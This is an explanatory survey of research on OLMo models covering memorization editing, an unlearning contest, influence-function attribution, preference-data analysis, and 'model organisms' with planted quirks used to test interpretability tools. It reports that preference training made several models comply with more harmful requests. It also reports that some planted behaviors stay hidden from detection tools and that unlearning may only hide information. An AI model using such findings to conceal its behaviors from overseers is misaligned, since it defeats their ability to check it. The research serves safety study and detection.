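For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them can stop the model from reciting it. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 other texts, while another has a curvature of 2 for all thousand. Averaged over the thousand texts, the first direction has a curvature of 0.1 and the second has 2. Averaging therefore makes a direction that serves one passage look flat compared with one that the model uses for all kinds of text.

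The edit works on the weight matrices in the model's MLP blocks, which are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of OLMo 2's training text through the model. For each matrix, record the numbers going in and the gradients coming back, which show how changes in the output would affect the loss.
2. Use these records to estimate the average curvature in each direction. Calculating it exactly would take too much computation, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC.
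3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, one for each direction, and rank them from highest to lowest curvature.
4. Keep the top components until they account for 60 percent of the total curvature, set the rest to zero, and put the matrix back together.

In the 7B model, which has 32 layers, they edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, a method that takes a list of memorized passages and learns which individual parameters to switch off. They also tried a simpler edit that ranks a matrix's components by size alone and needs no text.

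The researchers found memorized passages by giving the model 64 tokens from an excerpt of the training corpus and checking whether it predicted the next 48 exactly. They collected 1,000 passages, used half to train BalancedSubnet and to choose the settings for their own edit, and kept the other half for testing. They also tested on 512 famous quotations that they hadn't used for training or choosing settings. The last column of the table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

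| OLMo 2 7B | Recites training passages | Recites famous quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Ranking by size | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed passages similar to those on its list, and often replaced them with gibberish, such as the word "measure" repeated over and over. The curvature edit generalized much better to the quotations, but in the 7B model, ranking by size instead of curvature did about as well. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, which still reproduced 27.7 percent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6 percent after the edit that ranked by size.

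The edit also made the 7B model worse at math and at recalling facts. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent, while with BalancedSubnet it fell to 61.0 percent. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent, compared with 76.6 percent with BalancedSubnet. In one math problem, the edited model reasoned correctly up to the last line, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. But its score on true-or-false logic problems rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent.

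Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialized directions that the model uses for few other texts. They cannot say whether the model memorizes sums or calculates them with a fragile mechanism that the edit breaks. The edit harmed recall of rare facts most. Accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell 78 percent from its original level, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. This fits Krishnan and colleagues' finding that common facts are harder to remove, although Merullo's group used only a rough ranking of the facts, taken from the first OLMo model.

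In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the underlying idea on small networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 or so highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the network classified ordinary pictures almost as well as before but got fewer than 30 percent of the noise images right. The same procedure in the last layer did not separate ordinary pictures from noise at all. In a second experiment with mislabeled pictures, the separation across the whole network largely disappeared unless they measured curvature on correctly labeled data, so the choice of data for that measurement can matter a great deal to such an edit.

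Merullo and colleagues chose OLMo 2 partly because its pretraining data is public. They used the data to estimate curvature and to find memorized passages. Other web text would probably have worked for the curvature estimate, and famous quotations can reveal memorization in any open-weight model. But with the corpus, they could test a wider range of passages, including obscure web pages and boilerplate, and know that each one had been in the training data. With only the weights, they could still have reached their main result, but with less confidence about how widely it applies.

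### A contest in unlearning

SemEval is an annual set of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results of its 2025 contest in unlearning. The organizers, from Amazon and several universities, fine-tuned a 1B and a 7B OLMo model until both could recite 393 invented short stories, 405 invented biographies with fake details such as Social Security numbers, and 589 real biographies from the Wikipedia text in Dolma. They invited teams to remove half of these texts from the models.

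Twenty-four teams submitted programs rather than finished models, and the organizers ran these on texts that the teams had not seen. Otherwise a team could have started from the original OLMo and taught it only the texts to keep. The final score was the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Forgetting and keeping:** a combined score for 12 tests of whether the model could complete the documents or answer questions about them. A high score required failing on the half to forget and succeeding on the half to keep.
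- **Traces of training:** a membership inference test, which tries to tell biographies the model was trained on from similar ones by how well the model predicts them. The score is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, where AUC is 0.5 if the test does no better than guessing.
- **General ability:** accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The organizers disqualified any 7B model that scored below 0.371, or 75 percent of the original level.

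The AILS-NTUA team won with both models, scoring 0.706 with the 7B. The team trained a small set of added parameters and mixed each batch of texts to forget with a larger number of texts to keep. The 7B's MMLU score still fell from 0.494 to 0.443, and it answered some prompts with garbage.

The runner-up on the 7B model, ZJUKLAB, did better than the winner at forgetting the targeted material and keeping the rest (0.944 against 0.827), but scored only 0.048 on the test for traces of training. The organizers took this as a sign that the information was still partly there. The score alone cannot establish that, because a model also scores near zero if it has become unusually bad at predicting the forgotten biographies, which makes them just as easy to identify. The team's paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), argues that membership tests and measures of overlapping text are not enough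 to judge unlearning.

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tried to find where OLMo stores such facts. They asked the fine-tuned models for details about invented people and recorded the internal state at every layer. Then they added random noise to the person's name, which made the model answer wrongly, and restored the original state one position and layer at a time. Restoring it in layers 0 to 5 brought back the right answer, so they concluded that these early layers store the facts. This is only moderate evidence, because restoring a state soon after the noise enters may undo the damage before it spreads.

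Training only those layers preserved more of what the model was supposed to keep. In a trial, the 7B model scored 0.946 on questions about the texts it was meant to retain, compared with 0.341 when Agrawal and Huang trained all layers. On the organizers' larger set of texts, the 7B model's final score was 0.711, slightly above the winner's, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 0.275, close to guessing, and the organizers disqualified it. The same method came second on the 1B model.

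The contest could have used almost any open-weight model whose license allowed the organizers to share modified copies, such as Mistral 7B, whose license is as permissive as OLMo's. The organizers themselves trained the model on the texts, and none of the scores requires searching the pretraining data. They say they chose OLMo for its permissive license and public data. A companion paper, *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), adds that licensing kept them from releasing fine-tuned versions of models such as Llama. Others can use the public corpus to check which of the real biographies were already in OLMo's pretraining data, but the contest's results don't depend on that.

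### Removed or only hidden

The evidence from OLMo suggests that attempts to make a model forget hide information rather than erase it, at least for common facts. Similarly, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that 75 steps of further training on a small part of some "forgotten" news articles restored much of the information. Merullo and colleagues expect that passages suppressed by their edit might also return with more training, and they make "no claims about fully removing memories".

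The most direct check would be to compare the unlearned model with one trained from the start without the material. Ramakrishna and colleagues call this infeasible for language models because of the cost of pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk showed, by retraining a 1B model, that it is possible with a fully open model, at least on a small scale. Their model could still complete most of the passages they had removed from its data, probably because near-copies remained. An unlearned model that recites a passage may therefore be no worse than one that never trained on that exact text. None of the three OLMo studies compared an unlearned model with one retrained without the material.

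Near-copies also make it hard to decide what a model should forget. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched Olmo 3's mid-training data for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching text in at least 147 documents, including a computer program and a restaurant review. They tested whether such searches could guide unlearning. For each of six models, they picked 50 songs and books that the model could partly reproduce, collected matching text from the same data, and applied an unlearning method called SimNPO. On average, the number of excerpts the models could reproduce fell by 21.6 percent for the chosen works and by 26.2 percent for works the models were supposed to retain. Another method, which they tried on three of the models, removed far more of the chosen works but also removed nearly as much of the others.

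Two of the six models were Olmo 3 models, and the search covered some of their own training data, so this experiment also tests what access to the corpus adds. Only the 32B model consistently lost more of the chosen works than of the others, by 44.9 to 36.0 percent in this search. The 7B model hardly changed, losing 1.6 percent of the chosen works and 3.2 percent of the others. So far, Ai2's corpus has helped outsiders more with measuring what a model forgets than with making it forget selectively.

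## Tracing a model's behavior back to its training data

Data attribution looks for the training examples that caused a model's behavior. It works in the opposite direction from unlearning, which starts with a piece of text and measures what the model loses. In 2026 one group of outside researchers tried data attribution on Olmo 3's pretraining text and another on its preference data. A third group gave OLMo 2 deliberate quirks to test how well interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal states, can detect the effects of training.

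### How influence functions work

Nobody can retrain a model a billion times, leaving out a different document each time, so researchers use gradients to estimate what each document contributed. The gradient of a text lists how quickly the loss on that text would rise as each parameter increased. An influence function combines two gradients with the curvature of the loss:

influence of document d on question q = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(d)

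Here g(q) and g(d) are the gradients for the question and the document, and H is the matrix of the loss's curvature over all the training data. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the document's weight in training increased by a small amount ε, the loss on the question would fall by about ε times the influence. A negative influence means the loss would rise.

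Suppose a model has only two parameters. The curvature is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, and the question's gradient is (2, 1). Three documents then score as follows:

| Document | Gradient | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 2 × 4 ÷ 4 + 1 × 0 ÷ 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 3) | 2 × 0 ÷ 4 + 1 × 3 ÷ 1 | 3 |
| C | (−4, 1) | 2 × (−4) ÷ 4 + 1 × 1 ÷ 1 | −1 |

Giving document B an extra weight of 0.01 would lower the loss on the question by about 0.03, while giving C the same extra weight would raise it by 0.01. Without the division by curvature, A would score 8 and B only 3. Dividing by curvature accounts for the rest of the training data, which holds a parameter in place more firmly where the curvature is high, so one document can't move it far.

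### Which texts support social reasoning

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the curvature matrix H would have about 49 quintillion entries, and the gradient of a single document would take up 14 gigabytes. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), led from Georgia Tech, studies which kinds of text help a model reason about people. The team therefore used an approximation called TrackStar on Olmo 3 7B, which compresses each gradient to about 8 kilobytes, and estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents. Ruis (2024) had used influence functions to study mathematical reasoning and concluded that models apply procedures from documents with similar reasoning instead of looking up answers.

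Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, contains about 1.26 billion distinct documents. The researchers used automatic classifiers to sort 87 percent of them into 576 categories, one for each pairing of 24 topics with 24 formats, such as question-and-answer pages about social life. They left out code, mathematics, scientific preprints and Wikipedia, which the classifiers were not designed for. The largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so they took up to 10,000 documents from each, for a total of 5.68 million. They then averaged the influence scores within each category, because scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret.

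They did this for four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two are parts of MMLU, one testing knowledge of the social sciences and the other testing knowledge of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

*Capability Provenance in Language Models*, the study's project page, reports that SocialIQA's scores across the 576 categories correlated only weakly with those of the other three benchmarks, at 0.06 to 0.22. Those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, so in this respect knowledge of social science resembled knowledge of physics more than it resembled social reasoning. Literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer pages had a positive influence on SocialIQA, while the other benchmarks relied more on technical documentation and academic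 writing. The most extreme category, customer-support pages about literature, scored 16 standard deviations above the average category for SocialIQA and 7.3 below it for MMLU's social sciences. These pages are short, at 245 words on average, and full of "I", "you" and dialogue.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* sums this up as a contrast between narrative, interpersonal writing and expository material. But creative writing as a format had almost no influence on SocialIQA in either direction, and ten of the 20 most helpful categories were long expository texts such as manuals. "Conversational" may therefore describe the helpful text better than "narrative". *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) scored about 13 million passages of Dolma for narrative features such as events and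 setting, and researchers could use that dataset to test the difference.

The scores also describe a typical document in each category, not the category's total contribution to the model. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the categories by how much text they contain, technical and tutorial pages made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA because there are so many of them.

### Checking the estimates by unlearning

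To test these estimates, the researchers made the base model unlearn the 200 documents in a topic that ranked as most influential on a benchmark. They compared the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic, and repeated this three times for each of the 24 topics.

| Benchmark | Median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning influential documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
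| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU, STEM | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA, on which the model originally scored 80.3 percent, shows a clear effect in the expected direction. Ai2 describes this as a test on literature, the topic most closely tied to SocialIQA, but the 1.6-point change is the median over all 24 topics. The size of the random control sets is also unclear. The June paper says they were as large as the influential sets, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's data page, lists 1,000 random documents and 200 influential ones. If the data page is right, the influential sets had a larger effect with a fifth as many documents, which would strengthen the result.

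More seriously, almost any unlearning seems to hurt SocialIQA. When Matlin and colleagues unlearned documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge, the model lost 1.8 points on SocialIQA on average and only 0.3 on ARC-Challenge itself. Influential documents matter more to SocialIQA than random ones, but the experiment is weak evidence that they matter to social reasoning in particular.

For the other benchmarks, influence poorly predicted the effects of unlearning. Industrial documentation had the highest influence on both parts of MMLU, yet unlearning industrial documents did little damage to either. The unlearning may have hidden knowledge without removing it, or the influence estimates may have been wrong. The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is not true of large language models. The researchers also took the documents' gradients from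 the base model and the questions' gradients from the Instruct model, because the Instruct model follows the benchmarks' format more reliably. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) write in *Concept Influence* that influence functions take a lot of computation and usually start from single test examples, which can bias them. Averaging over thousands of questions, as the Georgia Tech team did, should reduce that bias.

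The whole project took about 37,000 hours on high-end Nvidia chips, while Bordt and Pawelczyk's modified 1B model took 2,880. The project's computing time would be enough to train about a dozen such models, each with a different category of text left out. This would directly measure what the influence scores estimate, although a 1B model might be too weak to show much on SocialIQA.

The researchers could not have done the study with the model's weights alone, because they needed documents that they knew the model had trained on. Other fully open models would also work, and the team has begun repeating the study on two of them, Comma and DCLM.

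### What preference data teaches a model

Preference training is much shorter than pretraining, so researchers can more easily repeat it with changes. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, the company behind the curvature edit, studied the preference data in Dolci. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, they asked whether a developer could find out what a preference dataset will teach a model before training on it.

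Their starting point is a known result about how a reward changes a model's answers when training also penalizes moving far from the original model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how strongly the penalty restrains the model. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 80 percent of the time and complies 20 percent of the time. Complying earns a reward of 1, refusing earns 0, and β is 0.5. The weight of complying grows from 0.2 to 0.2 × exp(2), or about 1.48, while the weight of refusing stays at 0.8. The model now complies 1.48 ÷ 2.28, or about 65 percent, of the time.

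In DPO, the reward is implicit in which answers the data marks as better, so training also rewards anything that tends to go with those answers. If the better answers happen to use more bold type, the model learns to use bold type.

To look for such patterns, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to get a list of concepts on which to compare answers. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces several thousand numbers, most of which help to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite these numbers as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as religious text or the wording of a refusal. Because one behavior can be spread over many narrow features, the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together.

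They then scored each feature on every pair of answers: +1 if it was active only in the preferred answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They grouped the pairs by topic and compared each group's average score with the average in the rest of the data. For example, if a refusal feature is active in 20 percent of the preferred answers about weapons and 50 percent of the rejected ones, its average score is −0.3. If its average elsewhere is +0.05, the difference is −0.35, which suggests that the data discourages refusals on this topic in particular. Comparing with the other pairs removes general differences, such as preferred answers being longer. The researchers kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

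To check the predictions, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measured how often each group of features appeared in its answers before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in these changes. A second version of the method, which starts from the type of prompt, accounted for 58 percent. Both checks used prompts from Dolci itself, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would behave on unfamiliar prompts.

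The most worrying discovery was a set of pairs in which the preferred answer complies with a harmful request. Bhalla and colleagues found that the 8B and 70B Llama models, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B all refused fewer harmful requests after DPO on Dolci. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was an improvement.

### Four remedies

The researchers tried four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted behavior. They report the effects on safety mainly as graphs:

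| Remedy | What changes during training | Effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The researchers remove examples, or single tokens, that show the behavior | Less consistent than reward shaping |
| Reward shaping | They subtract a score for the behavior from the reward | More refusals in most models, without more refusals of harmless requests |
| Activation steering | They push the model's internal state toward the behavior, so that its parameters have less need to learn it | Worked better on rejected answers than on preferred ones |
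| Inoculation prompting | They add an instruction that asks for the behavior, and drop it after training | No consistent improvement |

The formula helps explain why reward shaping did best. In the example above, subtracting 1 from the reward for complying would keep compliance at its original 20 percent, and subtracting 2 would lower it to about 3 percent. Filtering can stop a model from learning to comply, but it can't make the model refuse more than it did before.

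How well the remedies worked depended on the behavior. In a first test, the researchers planted traits in Llama 3.1 8B by altering the answers to 5 percent of the prompts in Dolci's fine-tuning and preference data. One trait was a habit of bringing up goblins. All four remedies reduced the planted traits, though token filtering worked less well on broad ones such as cheerfulness. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best against excessive formatting, but trying to reduce bold type often reduced tables and emoji as well.

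Rare behaviors tied to particular prompts were harder to prevent. The researchers tried to suppress four, but only one, inventing links to resources on sensitive topics, fell by a statistically reliable amount. Questionable fan fiction increased even after they removed matching examples from the preference data, perhaps because the earlier fine-tuning data contained many more. Ai2 (2026) describes one cluster of this fan fiction that few developers would have thought to test for, in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

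Comparing features only estimates what the data will teach. Experiments showed that DPO on Dolci made four models more compliant, and that changing the training reduced the effect. To test particular examples, researchers have to remove or alter them and train again. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* also did this with OLMo 2, which developed another harmful behavior during preference training. It ranked the preference data by several methods, then either removed the top 30,000 examples or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the DPO stage.

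Much of the work on Dolci, including the search for unwanted behaviors and the test with planted traits, used a Llama model, so it relied on the open data but not on Olmo's weights. Another public preference dataset would have been enough to demonstrate the method, but Dolci let the researchers find flaws in data that had shaped a released model. For the safety tests, they could also compare their own versions of Olmo 3 with Ai2's checkpoints from before and after DPO.

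### Quirks added during or after training

Researchers often test interpretability tools on "model organisms", which are models with planted behaviors, because they know in advance what the tools should find. They usually make one by fine-tuning a finished assistant on examples of a single quirk. This narrow training can leave a trace in the model's internal states even on prompts unrelated to the quirk, which makes the quirk easier to detect than a behavior that arose in ordinary training.

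In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They built 61 models from OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For the more realistic version, they repeated OLMo 2's original DPO stage with part of its data changed to fit the quirk, for example by rewriting existing answers to favor Italian food. They trained the other versions after the original training, using example conversations, preference pairs or invented documents, with or without unrelated text mixed in.

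A quirk that appears more often might be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until the different versions of a model with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Almost all showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the version trained in the original DPO stage. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in only 0.14 percent of answers on average.

They then applied four tools while the models handled prompts unrelated to the quirk:

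- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states.
- **Activation steering** takes the average difference between the internal states of the quirky model and those of the model it came from, and adds an amplified copy while the quirky model writes. Another language model reads the results and guesses the quirk.
- **The logit lens** translates an internal state into the words it points toward, and the researchers checked whether these had to do with the quirk.
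- **The Jacobian lens** does the same with a correction that makes it more useful in early layers.

Models that showed the same quirk equally often differed widely in how easily the tools exposed it. The versions trained within the original DPO stage were often among the hardest to interpret. Otherwise, no ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, tools and base models. Szablewski and colleagues also tried using sparse autoencoders to find the hidden behaviors in the finished models, but got too little signal to include them in the main results. The Goodfire study used autoencoders for a different task, comparing the texts in a dataset, so the two results don't conflict.

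These results come from experiments in which the researchers chose how to train each model and then measured the difference. But the versions differ in both their data and when the training happened, and the team altered the DPO data differently for each quirk, so it is hard to say which part of the training recipe hides a quirk. It is also an extrapolation to assume that harmful behaviors in large models would be as hard to find as a taste for Italian food in a small one.

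Even so, a tool's success on quirks added afterward is weak evidence that it would find a behavior the developer instilled by accident. Studies that use such models should at least train in the same quirk in several ways. The criticism applies less to Goodfire's planted traits, because the researchers mixed them into the normal fine-tuning and preference data.

To repeat OLMo 2's preference stage with a quirk added, the team needed Ai2's preference data, its recipe and the checkpoint from just before that stage. Outsiders could not do this for Gemma's preference stage because Google has not published the data. If a test only needs to be difficult, though, weights may be enough. The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, which trains a model without the quirk on conversations written by a teacher model that has it. Most of the 96 were far harder to interpret than their teachers.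 The teacher can even be an ordinary model prompted to act out the quirk, so distillation does not require the developer's training data.
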